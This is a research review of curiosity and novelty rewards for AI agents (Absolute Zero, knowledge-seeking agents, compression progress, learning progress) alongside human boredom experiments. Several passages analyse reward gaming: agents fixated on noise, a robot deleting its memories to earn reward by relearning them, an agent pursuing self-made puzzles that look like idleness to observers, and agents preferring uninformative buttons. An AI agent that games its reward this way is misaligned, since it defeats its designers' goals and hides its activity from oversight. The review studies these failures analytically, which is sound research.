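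*Absolute Zero*, published the same year by Zhao and colleagues, uses a reward that fades with mastery. A single model both proposes programming problems and tries to solve them. As proposer, it earns 1 minus its success rate on each problem, or nothing if it always or never solves the problem. A kind of problem that earns 0.875 when the model solves it one time in eight earns only 0.125 once the model solves it seven times in eight. The rule never changes, but the proposer has to keep finding harder problems to keep its reward high. Zhao and colleagues report that the proposed programs became more complex and more varied during training.

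This reward depends on difficulty rather than progress. If the model's success rate stayed at one in eight, the problem would keep earning 0.875, whereas a learning-progress reward would fall to zero. A question about a coin toss would earn 0.5 indefinitely. *Absolute Zero* guards against such randomness by running each proposed program more than once and rejecting it if the outputs differ.

*R-Zero*, a successor also from 2025, trains separate models to propose and solve problems, and extends the idea to problems that no program can check. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the proposer most when about half of the solver's attempts agree with that answer. These answers became less accurate as the problems grew harder, so a question could earn a high reward because it confused the solver rather than because the solver was ready to learn from it. Both projects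 judged their models mainly by scores on mathematics and other reasoning tests, which do not measure whether a finished model still favours half-solved problems once the reward for them has gone.

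## What does the agent do when little is left to learn?

Once an agent has learned most of what it can, it usually settles into doing its task if it also has a task reward. Without a task reward, it may become indifferent between its options and wander at random. If its world is too rich to learn completely, it keeps moving from subject to subject. An agent might also create novelty for itself, for example by forgetting something and learning it again.

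### When a task reward remains

An agent that receives a bonus for exploring on top of its task reward switches to the task once the bonus is smaller than the task reward it gives up by exploring. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent called BayesExp that instead uses an explicit rule to decide when to switch. It estimates how much information it could gain by exploring as well as possible. If the estimate is above a threshold, it explores for a set number of steps. Otherwise it takes one step to maximize its expected task reward, then checks again.

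The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the bursts of exploration get longer. Each burst lasts until later steps make up a share of the total discounted weight no larger than the threshold. With γ = 0.99, that takes 299 steps for a threshold of 0.05 and 459 steps for a threshold of 0.01.

If the threshold falls at a suitable rate, the share of time the agent spends exploring and its average shortfall from the best possible policy both shrink to zero. But the agent can still return to questions it had earlier ignored. If the household robot could learn 0.02 bits by searching the attic, it would ignore the attic at a threshold of 0.05 bits but search it once the threshold fell to 0.01.

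This persistence can be dangerous. Catt (2022) warns in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that agents with this kind of long-run guarantee are eventually incapacitated. In a world with traps, an agent that never stops trying new things will sooner or later try something it cannot recover from.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent with no task reward, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It therefore never has to choose between exploring and collecting rewards.

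The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and gives each world ν a weight w(ν), its probability of being the real one. Its forecast for an observation e averages over the worlds:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the two kinds of uncertainty behind the noisy-TV problem appear separately here. The weights w(ν) reflect the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, and the probabilities ν(e) reflect noise in the world.

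An entropy-seeking agent receives −log₂ ξ(e), which is large whenever the observation was improbable, for either reason. Its average reward is the entropy of its forecast, a measure in bits of how unpredictable the next observation is. An information-seeking agent is rewarded only for a reduction in its uncertainty about which world it is in. On average, this equals

entropy of the forecast − average entropy within each possible world

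The subtraction removes the noise. Suppose a screen of static shows one of 16 equally likely patterns. A reliable lever either always opens the puzzle box or never does, and the robot considers the two equally likely. An unreliable lever opens the box either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, again with equal odds. Before the robot has tried any of them, the average rewards in bits are as follows.

| Activity | Entropy of the forecast | Noise within each world | Expected information |
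|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Pulling the reliable lever | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pulling the unreliable lever | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The entropy-seeker watches static and keeps getting 4 bits from every screen. The information-seeker pulls the reliable lever once and learns everything about it. It then turns to the unreliable lever, where the information it expects from another pull falls to 0.21 bits after one pull and approaches zero after many. An entropy-seeker that kept pulling the unreliable lever would always get about 0.47 bits per pull from the noise alone.

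If no possible world contains noise, the subtraction makes no difference and the two agents coincide, as Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Orseau's 2011 agent was designed for worlds without noise. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau concedes that this agent could become addicted to noise and stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced the information-seeking version in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* to deal with noisy worlds. They show that it learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A trap makes every future observation easy to predict but leaves the agent nothing to learn.

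In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested the agents in a small simulated maze. When a tile beside the starting point produced random observations, the entropy-seekers stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeker ignored it and explored normally. Aslanides built the tile to be more surprising than anything else in the maze, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often it would happen.

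### Once the world is known

In another test, Aslanides put the information-seeker in a maze with a single dispenser, and the agent's possible worlds differed only in where the dispenser was. Once the agent found it, only one possible world remained, so every action had an expected reward of exactly zero. The agent then chose its actions at random and wandered. In 50 runs of 200 steps, it visited an average of 77 per cent of the reachable tiles. This share varied a great deal between runs, because an agent that found the dispenser early had no reason to keep exploring.

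Aslanides then gave the agent a different set of possible worlds, in which any tile might hold a dispenser regardless of what the others held. In the same maze, the agent now visited 99 per cent of the tiles on average, with little variation. By step 200 it had long since explored the maze, but it still had a little to learn about how likely each tile was to dispense something. An agent that considers more possibilities can therefore keep learning from a world after another agent has learned all it can.

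An agent is completely indifferent only when its options tie exactly, because it can still rank them by tiny rewards. An agent that considers a very broad range of worlds may never reach a tie, because there will always be theories it has not ruled out. Aslanides gives the example of the theory that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. By Wednesday the agent can reject that theory, but not a version in which emeralds turn blue a week later.

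In some environments, there is also always more to learn. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts the traditional setting, where there is a fixed thing to learn and researchers regard the agent as "done" once it performs about as well as if it had known that thing from the start, with one where there may be no fixed thing to learn and an agent that performs well should never stop acquiring knowledge. In the second setting, a robot rewarded for information could change targets indefinitely without its objective changing.

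### The alarm machine

Agents may also stop learning about the world while there are still important things to find out. Viteri and colleagues designed their alarm machine to show how this can happen even if an agent maximises its reward perfectly.

The agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing by pressing one of three buttons. Pressing "inspect" gives the agent a digit that answers the question about the alarm, along with a random colour, and switches the display off. Pressing either of the two "play" buttons gives a random digit and colour and keeps the display running. After that, the machine alternates between display steps and alarm steps. At a display step, if the display is running, it shows a digit that depends on which button the agent just pressed and a colour chosen by a coin toss. At an alarm step, the agent observes whether the alarm rings, in either mode.

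For rewards that depend on beliefs, the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm will never ring, 1/4 that it will ring at the first alarm step, 1/8 at the second, and so on.

Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by whether its history could substitute for the history another policy would have produced. An agent that inspected can pass this test because it knows how the display works. It can toss coins to produce a realistic display record, then copy in the alarm observations it made. An agent that played cannot reproduce the inspection's answer, because an alarm that has stayed silent so far might still ring later.

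How much the playing agent has lost depends on the standard. After ten silent alarm steps, it gives a later ring a probability of 1 in 1,025, so if it guessed "never", it would rarely be wrong on average. But Viteri and colleagues require the stand-in history to be accurate in every possible world, including one where the alarm rings at the thousandth alarm step. By that standard, the playing agent's error can never fall below one half.

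Agents with a count-based bonus, a reward for surprise or a reward for empowerment choose to play. The count-based bonus favors playing because an agent that inspects sees almost only zeros afterward, whereas one that plays sees several symbols, each of which it has seen less often. By the paper's bounds, the inspecting agent gets at most 202 points of bonus over 10,000 steps, while an agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons gets at least 278.

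Yet all policies tie if the engineers sum the same bonus forever or average it over unlimited time. After H steps, every policy's total lies between √H and 4√H, so as H increases, every total grows without limit and every average per step falls to zero. The policies tie even though the agent that plays has a larger total at every sufficiently large finite H.

An agent rewarded for information gain prefers to inspect, at any discount factor between 0 and 1 and over any fixed period. Inspecting gives it one bit at the start, while an agent that plays gets that bit only after the alarm or a long silence. This preference also disappears if the reward is summed forever without discounting, because every policy then collects an average of two bits.

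These results depend on some unusual features of the machine. The first choice is permanent, but a robot in a house could usually inspect something first and play afterwards. There are also infinitely many possible alarm times. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are only finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability, total information gain increases whenever exploration strictly improves. They also study perfect maximisers, whereas an agent still learning how to earn its rewards might inspect by accident.

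### Learning in stages

Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other ways to reward an agent for changing its beliefs. Their example world is described by four unknown bits, with all 16 possibilities equally likely. The agent can either learn all four bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Without discounting, the total rewards are as follows.

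| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities (Hellinger) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

An agent rewarded by either of the last two measures prefers to learn less. Viteri and colleagues show that this is also true at any discount factor from 0.9 up to 1. Average information gain depends only on how uncertain the agent is at the start and at the end, so learning in stages earns nothing extra. Under the absolute measure, learning in stages can earn more than learning everything at once, even if the agent learns less overall. Learning one bit always earns 1 point, however many possibilities are left, while learning four bits at once earns less than 2, so the agent would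 have a reason to spread out its learning.

Compression progress has a different weakness, which is that an agent can maximize it without learning about the world. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the world as a 0 or a 1, and the other shows the result of a single coin toss. After the first press, the machine repeats the same bit forever. Both buttons therefore produce a random bit followed by endless copies of it, and the two sequences are equally easy to compress. If the compressor has no information about which button is which, there is at least one way to wire the machine so that a policy of pressing the uninformative button achieves the most compression progress possible. They leave open whether this also holds for a compressor that knows what the possible worlds are.

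### Data with a hidden key

The machine with two buttons gives its agent only a little to compress. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) describes a method, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk, for producing any amount of compression progress.

A pseudorandom number generator is a program that turns a short key, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose the robot finds a file of about a million bits that such a program produced from a 20-bit seed. If the robot has limited computing power, it cannot find the pattern and has to store the whole file. If it then finds the seed in a drawer, it can replace the file with the seed and a short program, which saves nearly a million bits. Schmidhuber's theory would make this one of the most interesting events in the robot's life, but Looks points out that most people would find it very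 uninteresting. The robot could repeat the experience with every file and drawer it came across.

Looks also explains when the objection fails. If the robot's measure of compression counts only description length, not running time, the robot does not need to find the seed. It can store the file's first few bits with a program that tries every seed until one matches them, and this description is already about as short as one that contains the seed. If the measure adds the logarithm of the running time, as one of Schmidhuber's versions does, finding the seed saves only about log₂ 20, or roughly 4 bits.

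Both replies assume that the robot can find a program that searches through every seed and has enough computing power to run it. That is realistic for a seed of 20 bits but not for one of 200. Looks notes that Schmidhuber intended his principle for agents with limited computing power, the agents the objection affects. Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, with a weight of zero for pseudorandom files and more for books or images of human faces. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. The designer, rather than the principle of compression, then determines much of what the agent finds interesting.

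A knowledge-seeker has some protection against such distractions. Orseau repeats in the MIRI interview that it learns nothing from data it created itself, so it has no lasting use for a delusion box. But it can still collect trivial facts that it doesn't know. If someone leaves a printed table of random digits in the attic, and the agent's possible worlds differ in what the table contains, then every page will give it information. The information-seeker may therefore read a list of a million past coin tosses, even though it ignores a coin that someone is still tossing.

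### Self-made puzzles and deliberate forgetting

Orseau's argument works best for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which knows what a program will print as soon as it has read it. A real robot can write a ten-line program without knowing what it will print. It could set itself problems like this, look for patterns in the results and earn rewards for compression progress without learning anything new about the house. If it kept finding problems that needed new methods, the rewards might never run out. Its target would then be inside its own computer, and an observer watching its movements could easily think it was idle.

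Another way to create novelty is to forget something and learn it again. Whether the agent gains reward this way depends on how the engineers calculate it. Suppose the robot deletes what it has learned about the levers, so that its stored records of them take 500 more bits to encode. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history, so the robot receives −500 for forgetting and +500 for relearning. These add up to zero, or to less than zero with discounting, because the penalty comes first.

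The robot gains net reward by forgetting and relearning if the engineers treat losses as zero. It can also gain if it deletes its records of the levers along with its knowledge of them, because the loss can then no longer be measured and the levers count as a new subject. A reward for the absolute change in belief is worse still, because it rewards the robot for becoming less certain as well as more certain. With information gain, the two changes cancel out as long as the score includes the loss.

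A robot can also lose memories by accident. Orseau gives the example of amnesia after a collision. Old subjects would then become rewarding again, and the robot might not be able to tell that it had studied them before.

### Making discoveries last

Looks's second caveat is that people often discount future rewards hyperbolically. They value a reward r that is t steps away at about r/(1 + t), instead of discounting it by the same factor at every step. Suppose a reader would get 4 points of enjoyment from skipping to the last page of a detective story tonight, or 10 points from reaching it properly three evenings later. Tonight, skipping ahead is worth 4 and waiting is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so the reader skips ahead. Ten evenings earlier, the same options were worth 4/11 = 0.36 and 10/14 = 0.71, so the reader planned to wait.

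Looks applies this to someone studying a complex painting, who comes to understand it part by part. According to Schmidhuber's theory, the viewer should choose the order that yields the most compression progress. Looks objects that a hyperbolic discounter cannot stick to this order, because some other order will offer more reward right away. The viewer therefore uses up the painting's interest too soon, which Looks calls premature satiation. He suggests that people prefer experiences that limit how fast they can make discoveries, even when a perfectly rational agent could get more out of one without such limits.

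The paper offers this as a hypothesis and reports no test of it. If it is right, people's interest in something depends on both how fast it reveals its patterns and how many are left. An agent with a fixed discount factor does not need such outside pacing, because its discounting is time-consistent.

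## What does research on human boredom show?

Psychologists commonly define boredom as the unpleasant state of wanting to do something satisfying and being unable to. Like a fading reward, it can lead someone to leave a familiar activity. In experiments, people left games in which they learned nothing, even when those games paid the most. But human boredom also depends on factors that most novelty bonuses leave out, such as whether an activity seems meaningful and what the person expects to do next.

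### Four explanations

Boredom may signal that it is worth exploring elsewhere. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) models an activity's value as its expected reward plus its value of information, which is how much learning from it will improve the person's later choices. In this model, a person becomes bored when something else has a higher value than the current activity.

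Their example has two options. One always gives 1 point. The other starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 point at every step, with equal chances. Someone who keeps choosing the steady option still expects the other to give 0 on average, but becomes less and less sure. This gives them a growing reason to try it, even though the steady option's reward stays the same. Suppose that trying it takes one turn, which means giving up 1 point on average, and that the person can use what they find on the next three turns. After two or three steps, trying it would bring an average benefit of 0.75 points, which is less than the point given up. After four steps the benefit is 1.31 points, so trying it is worthwhile. With ten later turns instead of three, it would be worthwhile after two steps.

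Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, put more emphasis on the current activity. They propose that people become bored when it offers little useful information, either because they already know it well or because it is too random to learn. Better opportunities elsewhere add to the boredom. On this account, people would leave an activity when they stop learning from it, even if it still brings high rewards. A learning-progress reward would make a machine do much the same.

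*Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (Trudel, Risko and colleagues, 2025) compares boredom to the signals that keep body temperature within a healthy range. On this account, people try to keep their mental engagement within a range, and can become bored when a task is too easy or too hard. The range shifts with experience, so someone used to constant stimulation may need more of it than another person who knows the task equally well. People can also learn to foresee boredom and avoid it. The account allows for a person to relax in a quiet room, learn nothing and be content. Most of the account is untested, although it fits earlier experiments in which people were most bored when a task was very easy or very difficult.

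*Boredom and curiosity* (Seiler and Dan, 2024) compares boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. A bored person will turn to almost any source of information, just as a hungry person will eat almost anything. Curiosity draws people towards information that would fill a particular gap in their knowledge. Boredom therefore affects when people leave an activity, but not what they choose next. Seiler and Dan predict that people who are easily bored but not very curious will know a little about many unrelated things. They cite a study in which some people browsing an online encyclopedia jumped between very different articles while others followed closely related ones. The link between jumping and boredom is their own interpretation.

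### Leaving the games that paid best

Geana and colleagues tested their account on 25 students, who played 24 short games in about an hour. In each game, a machine produced 30 numbers between 0 and 100, and the students tried to predict each one, earning more points for closer predictions. They also rated their boredom on a slider. Geana's doctoral thesis, *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (2015), describes the same experiment and reports the average ratings.

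| Game | What the player could learn | Average boredom |
|---|---|---|
| The next number is on the screen | Nothing, since the player has the answer | 80 |
| All numbers are equally likely | Nothing that helps with prediction | 63 |
| Numbers cluster around a hidden average | The average | 41 |

Players were less bored in games where their errors changed more. Changes in error accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in boredom according to the 2016 paper, but 58 per cent according to the thesis. Both figures come from grouped averages, which tend to make a relationship look stronger than it is for individual ratings.

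The random games received middling boredom ratings, though these did not differ clearly from those of the other games. Players needed several numbers to realise that there was no pattern. Their boredom started near the level of the learnable games and ended near that of the games with the answer on the screen.

However, the boredom ratings did not simply follow the rate of learning. By the second half of a learnable game, players had almost stopped improving, yet they were still less bored than players who could see the answer. Geana suggests this was because they moved the slider only a little from its previous position each time. Boredom also rose by similar amounts over the hour in all three kinds of game, so part of it seems to have come from time spent on the whole task.

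In a second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked. Each game lasted up to 100 numbers, but the session ended after about 50 minutes however many games they played. They stayed longest in the learnable games, although the games that showed the answer paid the most, and nobody played any game to the end. Leaving early cost them about one or two dollars. In a pilot test with a different, monotonous task, Geana offered people as much as $40, and they still stopped sooner than they would have if they cared only about money. Some caution is needed because the 2016 paper lists 20 participants but reports a statistical test that requires 24.

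The third experiment varied what people had to look forward to. Forty students spent 20 minutes choosing between simulated slot machines. Each knew whether they would then watch an interesting video, count the words in an article on mathematical typography, or do something of intermediate interest. Students expecting the video found the slot machines more boring than those expecting to count words did, although they could not start the video any sooner. Students who were more bored also tried the less familiar machine more often, but only in games with six free choices, where they could use what they learned, and not in games with one. The researchers did not control how bored each student was, so this result does not prove that boredom caused the exploring.

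Geana's thesis also tests whether people will leave a rewarding place to learn about the wider world. Twenty people controlled an archer who faced seven waves of enemies. Each wave appeared around its own location, and the average of those locations showed where a final enemy, worth 30 points, would appear. Players could run from a wave, giving up easy hits for a new clue. They left early waves sooner than later ones, as they should if clues are most useful at the start. But they had only 150 arrows, and saving arrows early to use later could produce the same pattern. In the number games, which had no final target to learn about, people left sooner as the session went on.

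### A preference for variety

The number games involved points and effort as well as boredom. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (Seiler, Dan and colleagues, 2022) removed the points. Participants repeatedly clicked one of two buttons, and each click showed a picture of an everyday object. One button always showed the same picture, while the other showed pictures from a library of 449. Some participants also did a version with spoken words.

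In two laboratory groups of 49 and 53 people and an online group of 40, participants soon avoided the monotonous button about 80 per cent of the time. After Seiler and colleagues corrected for people's habit of favouring one side, the median preference for variety was between 0.20 and 0.30 in the laboratory and 0.12 online, on a scale where 0 means no preference. People who avoided monotony more also tended to report more boredom on a questionnaire. The correlation was 0.32 in the group used to confirm the link, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people.

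Another 148 people did the task with 13 pairs of libraries. Their preference for variety was stronger when one button had eight pictures and the other had one than when they had 64 and eight, although the ratio is the same. Seiler and colleagues explain this by the entropy of the pictures each person had seen. A button that has shown the same picture every time has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that has shown eight pictures equally often has 3 bits. After ten clicks on each button, a person can have seen at most ten pictures from the library of 64, which gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, barely more than the eight-picture button can reach. The one-picture button stays at 0.

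A model based on the difference in entropy and the side each person usually chose predicted up to 77 per cent of choices. When the two libraries were the same size, it still predicted about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The pictures came in no learnable order, so these participants behaved somewhat like an entropy-seeking agent, which would choose to watch static. Geana's participants, in contrast, preferred learnable numbers to random ones. Seiler and Dan argue that noise bores people because they cannot extract any information from it, however much it varies. Pictures of familiar objects, unlike noise, mean something to the people who see them. But the picture task never offered a learnable sequence, so we cannot tell from it whether people would have preferred one.

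### Electric shocks

Seiler and Dan also cite studies in which people gave themselves electric shocks, as evidence that boredom can drive people towards almost anything. In the best-known, a 2014 experiment, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked 55 students to sit alone for 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. The students could also press a button to receive a shock they had already felt. Most had said they would pay to avoid another, but 25 students pressed the button at least once. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people find it unpleasant to be alone with their thoughts.

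Fox and colleagues (2014) replied in *Is thinking really aversive?* that only 17 per cent of participants took more than two shocks, so nearly everyone spent nearly all the time thinking. The original team (Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) answered in *Would you fund this movie?* that people did not much enjoy deliberate thinking, even with time to prepare and a choice of topics.

Neither side's argument shows that boredom made the students shock themselves. Those who took shocks did not rate the period as more boring than those who took none. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, looked for other motives in four experiments with 254 people. In the first, 70 people had four buttons, which gave a mild shock, a familiar one, a strong one or one of random strength. Sixty-two people shocked themselves, and most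 of them tried all four buttons, though the mild shock should have been enough if they only wanted a distraction.

In that experiment, people who took more shocks did report more boredom, with a correlation of 0.31, but they also reported more excitement. Across the series, people chose strong shocks even when they could have had a mild one or none. They shocked themselves about as much when they had help thinking pleasant thoughts as when their thoughts were unpleasant. Eder and colleagues conclude that many participants were curious about what the shocks would feel like.

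If so, people were seeking a particular piece of information, and the shocks are poor evidence for an undirected hunger. Seiler and Dan also cite experiments in which bored people chose to look at unpleasant pictures. These results fit their account, although curiosity could again partly explain the choice.

### An agent built to get bored

Yu, Chang and Kanai built an artificial agent in which boredom and curiosity reinforce each other (*Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, 2019). They compare its parts to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog learns to predict where the child usually throws, and the game becomes dull once the dog can predict every throw. The child then has to find new throws to keep the dog learning.

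The child corresponds to the agent's policy and a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The dog corresponds to a meta-model, which has to predict the next state without knowing the action. At each step, the program measures the gap between the two predictions, trains the meta-model and measures the gap again. The reward is

r = D(P‖Q before training) − D(P‖Q after training)

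where P is the forward model's prediction, Q is the meta-model's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose the household robot turns left, and its forward model predicts with certainty that the robot will end up on the left. If the meta-model gives this outcome a probability of 1/4, the gap is 2 bits. Training raises the probability to 1/2, which cuts the gap to 1 bit and earns the robot 1 bit of reward. Once the probability reaches 0.9, turning left can earn only another 0.15 bits. If the probability for turning right is then 0.1, its gap is 3.3 bits, so the robot can gain much more by turning right. Like other learning-progress rewards, this one fades as the meta-model learns.

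This design could also make old activities rewarding again. If the meta-model learned only from recent turns, a long series of right turns would make left turns surprising once more. Yu and colleagues train it on stored experience, which should limit this effect.

Yu and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated square with one point that pulled it in and others that pushed it away. There was no task reward and no randomness. Each agent gathered data for 30,000 steps, then went on training without moving. They ran each version 128 times and measured how well its forward model predicted movements across the whole square.

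| Agent | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Trained on evenly spaced data from the whole square | 0.84% |
| Rewarded by the boredom method | 1.24% |
| Rewarded for improving its forward model | 1.29% |
| Given rewards sampled from the boredom agent's record | 1.30% |
| Given meaningless random rewards | 1.63% |
| Chose actions at random | 22.1% |

The boredom agent explored about as widely as an ordinary learning-progress agent, with a very small but statistically significant advantage. The agent with meaningless rewards achieved most of the improvement from 22.1 per cent to 1.24, so boredom cannot explain most of it. The agent that acted at random did badly because the attracting point captured it. The environment had no noise, so the experiment could not test whether the boredom method copes with static. Yu and colleagues recorded how much of the square the agents covered, but not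 how long each kind of movement stayed rewarding.

### How far does the comparison with machines go?

In Geana's number games, people gave up task reward to leave activities they could no longer learn from, as a machine can do when it receives a bonus for learning. This is the similarity that matters most for goal drift. The effect of the promised video is harder to reproduce in a machine. An agent that plans correctly compares only the options it can choose, so a video it can watch in 20 minutes regardless of its choices should not affect which slot machine it picks now. Geana and colleagues suggest that people estimate the value of their alternatives very broadly and sometimes apply that estimate where it is irrelevant.

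Human interest also seems to recover after a break. A bonus of 1/√n does not, because it depends only on the number of visits. Agrawal and colleagues instead let the value of information grow back with time, like the bonus in Dyna-Q+:

VOI = U₀(1 − e^(−kN))

Here N is the number of trials since the last visit, U₀ is the maximum value and k reflects how often the world is likely to change. With k = 0.1, the value returns to 63 per cent of its maximum after ten trials and 95 per cent after 30. In the simulation, an agent kept returning to check the neglected end of a maze whose rewards swapped places every five trials. It earned the most with a moderate k, which made it check often enough to notice changes but not so often that it wasted time.

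Agrawal and colleagues did not fit this formula to people's ratings. They describe experiments in which people did better at a task requiring steady attention after resting or doing a very different task. But those experiments measured performance, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute the benefit of rest to relief from fatigue, which they distinguish from boredom. In their theory, fatigue signals that the brain would benefit from going over what it already knows, while boredom signals that it would benefit from new information. The experiments therefore do not show that interest recovers at any particular rate. A machine's interest will recover if engineers add a term like this one or if the machine forgets, but we cannot assume that it will recover just because ours does.

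People can also keep going while bored. Participants in the picture task kept clicking as their average boredom rose from 35 to 91 on a 100-point scale. Trudel and colleagues note that people persist with hard tasks they find meaningful, and even build model cathedrals out of toothpicks. Workers may stay in dull jobs and relieve the boredom by reading novels or writing letters on the side. A machine with a fading bonus has a reason to keep working only if it also receives a task reward.

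The shifting range of engagement that Trudel and colleagues describe has a closer parallel in machines whose bonuses are rescaled by the size of recent ones. A small bonus counts for less after a series of large ones, much as ordinary activities may seem dull to people used to a lot of stimulation. The parallel is speculative because nobody has yet shown that people's ranges shift in this way.

The measurements also differ, because engineers can record every bonus a machine receives, while psychologists often have to ask people how bored they are. In one study that Agrawal and colleagues cite, a task meant to bore people raised their reported fatigue more than one meant to demand effort. The participants may have been tired as well as bored, or may have understood the scale differently from the researchers. Most of the experiments also lasted an hour or less and relied heavily on students,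 so they give little guidance on how a person's interests change over years, let alone a machine's.

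## Can the sequence of interests be predicted?

We can usually predict that an agent will lose interest in something it can master, but predicting what it will turn to next is much harder. Where the agent ends up can be easier to predict than the route it takes, at least in a small world with a limited number of things to learn.

### What each prediction requires

To predict that the household robot will lose interest in the puzzle box, we need to know how its reward depends on experience. For a count-based bonus, the engineers' formula and the number of visits are enough. For a learning-progress reward, we need the robot's learning curve, which shows how its errors will fall with practice. This curve depends on the robot as well as the box. Oudeyer and colleagues use the term "progress niche" for a situation that currently offers an agent a lot of progress. They stress that a niche depends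 on the agent's body, its learning method and how far it has developed. For example, a drawer might occupy one robot for a week but offer no progress to another that cannot grip the handle.

To predict the robot's next interest, we need the same information about every alternative. Suppose another session would save the robot 40 bits at the puzzle, 100 in the attic and 98 in the cellar. Even if our estimates are off by 20 per cent, we can be confident that the robot will leave the puzzle. But an error of 3 per cent could make us name the wrong room.

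We also need to know how the agent measures progress. *The Curious U* (2025) points out that the theory of learning progress does not specify a single formula, and that researchers have proposed several. Two robots with the same history can make different choices if they use different formulas. Suppose the robot's success rate in its last four sessions was 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 with the puzzle, and 0.3, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.45 with a set of drawers. If the robot compares only the last two sessions, the drawers offer more progress (0.1 against 0). If it compares the last session with the first, the puzzle offers more (0.4 against 0.15).

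To predict where the robot ends up, we need to know everything it could learn, how far ahead it plans, how much it remembers and whether it has a task reward. We may not need to know the order in which it learns things. The robot with three screens, for example, mastered both patterns and saved 1350 bits whichever pattern it finished first.

### Stages in a robot's play

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested their learning-progress method on a simulated robot that moved around and made sounds near a toy. The effect of its movements was easy to predict for one range of sounds, harder but learnable for another, and impossible to learn for a third. In a typical run, the robot began with the easy range and switched to the harder one after about 3,000 actions. It then spent 85 per cent of its time there, and most of the rest went on random actions that the researchers had built in. Its learning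 levelled off after about 5,000 actions, and the standard deviation of this time over 100 runs was only 452 actions. An observer could therefore have predicted the robot's next interest and roughly when the robot would master it, although there was only one useful switch to make.

The same team's Playground Experiment offered more activities to a physical robot on a play mat. The robot, a Sony AIBO robot dog, had one toy it could bite and another it could hit. It could turn its head, bite or hit, and it chose the direction, depth or strength of each movement. Its sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot started with no information about how its movements and sensor readings were connected, for example that it had to face a toy to bite it.

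In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot acted at random at first, then spent a while just looking around. Next it tried biting, then hitting, in all directions. It then studied how one of the toys moved in and out of view as the robot turned its head. After that it repeatedly bit the right toy, and finally repeatedly hit the right toy.

Each experiment with the physical robot took many hours, so the researchers used a simulation to repeat it 200 times. They recorded several thousand of the robot's actions and trained a program to predict what the sensors would detect after each one. They then connected the curiosity method to this program instead of the robot.

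They counted a run as following the complete order if looking around came first, aimless biting came before biting the right toy, and aimless hitting came before hitting the right toy. This happened in 34 per cent of runs. If each of these five stages had occurred once in a random order, the figure would have been about 5 per cent (1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2). The order appeared much more often than chance would produce, but about two-thirds of runs departed from it. In one unusual run, the robot concentrated on hitting before biting. In another, it concentrated on hitting the right toy before anything else.

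What the robot learned was more predictable than the order in which it learned it. In every run, the robot learned to bite the right toy consistently, and in 78 per cent of runs it also learned to hit the right toy consistently. Long sequences are hard to predict even when each part is fairly regular. If four independent regularities each held in three runs out of four, all four would hold in only 32 per cent of runs.

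Oudeyer and colleagues relate the order of the robot's interests to the complexity of the actions. The robot had to set two numbers to look somewhere, three to bite and four to hit. A forecaster could use this as a rough guide without knowing the full learning curves. But the experiment was simpler than most real settings, because the toys returned to rest after every action. The simulated runs all used the same model of one robot and one play mat, so they show how much chance events alone can change the order. Differences between robots or rooms could add more variation.

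### From moving around to playing with objects

Rewards other than learning progress can also produce stages. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, used a prediction-error bonus. Their simulated agent was a sphere in a room ten metres square, with one or two objects it could push and turn from up to two metres away. In the main version, one neural network used images from before and after an action to estimate what the action had been. A second network predicted the size of the first network's errors, and the agent favoured actions it expected to cause large errors.

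At first the agent mostly moved around and rarely touched the object. Its errors fell as it learned the effects of its own movements, then rose again when it started to seek out the object. By the end, it had the object in view and within reach in 61 per cent of frames, compared with 0.4 per cent for an agent that acted at random. The main results also held when Haber and colleagues halved the size of the room and the agent's maximum speed.

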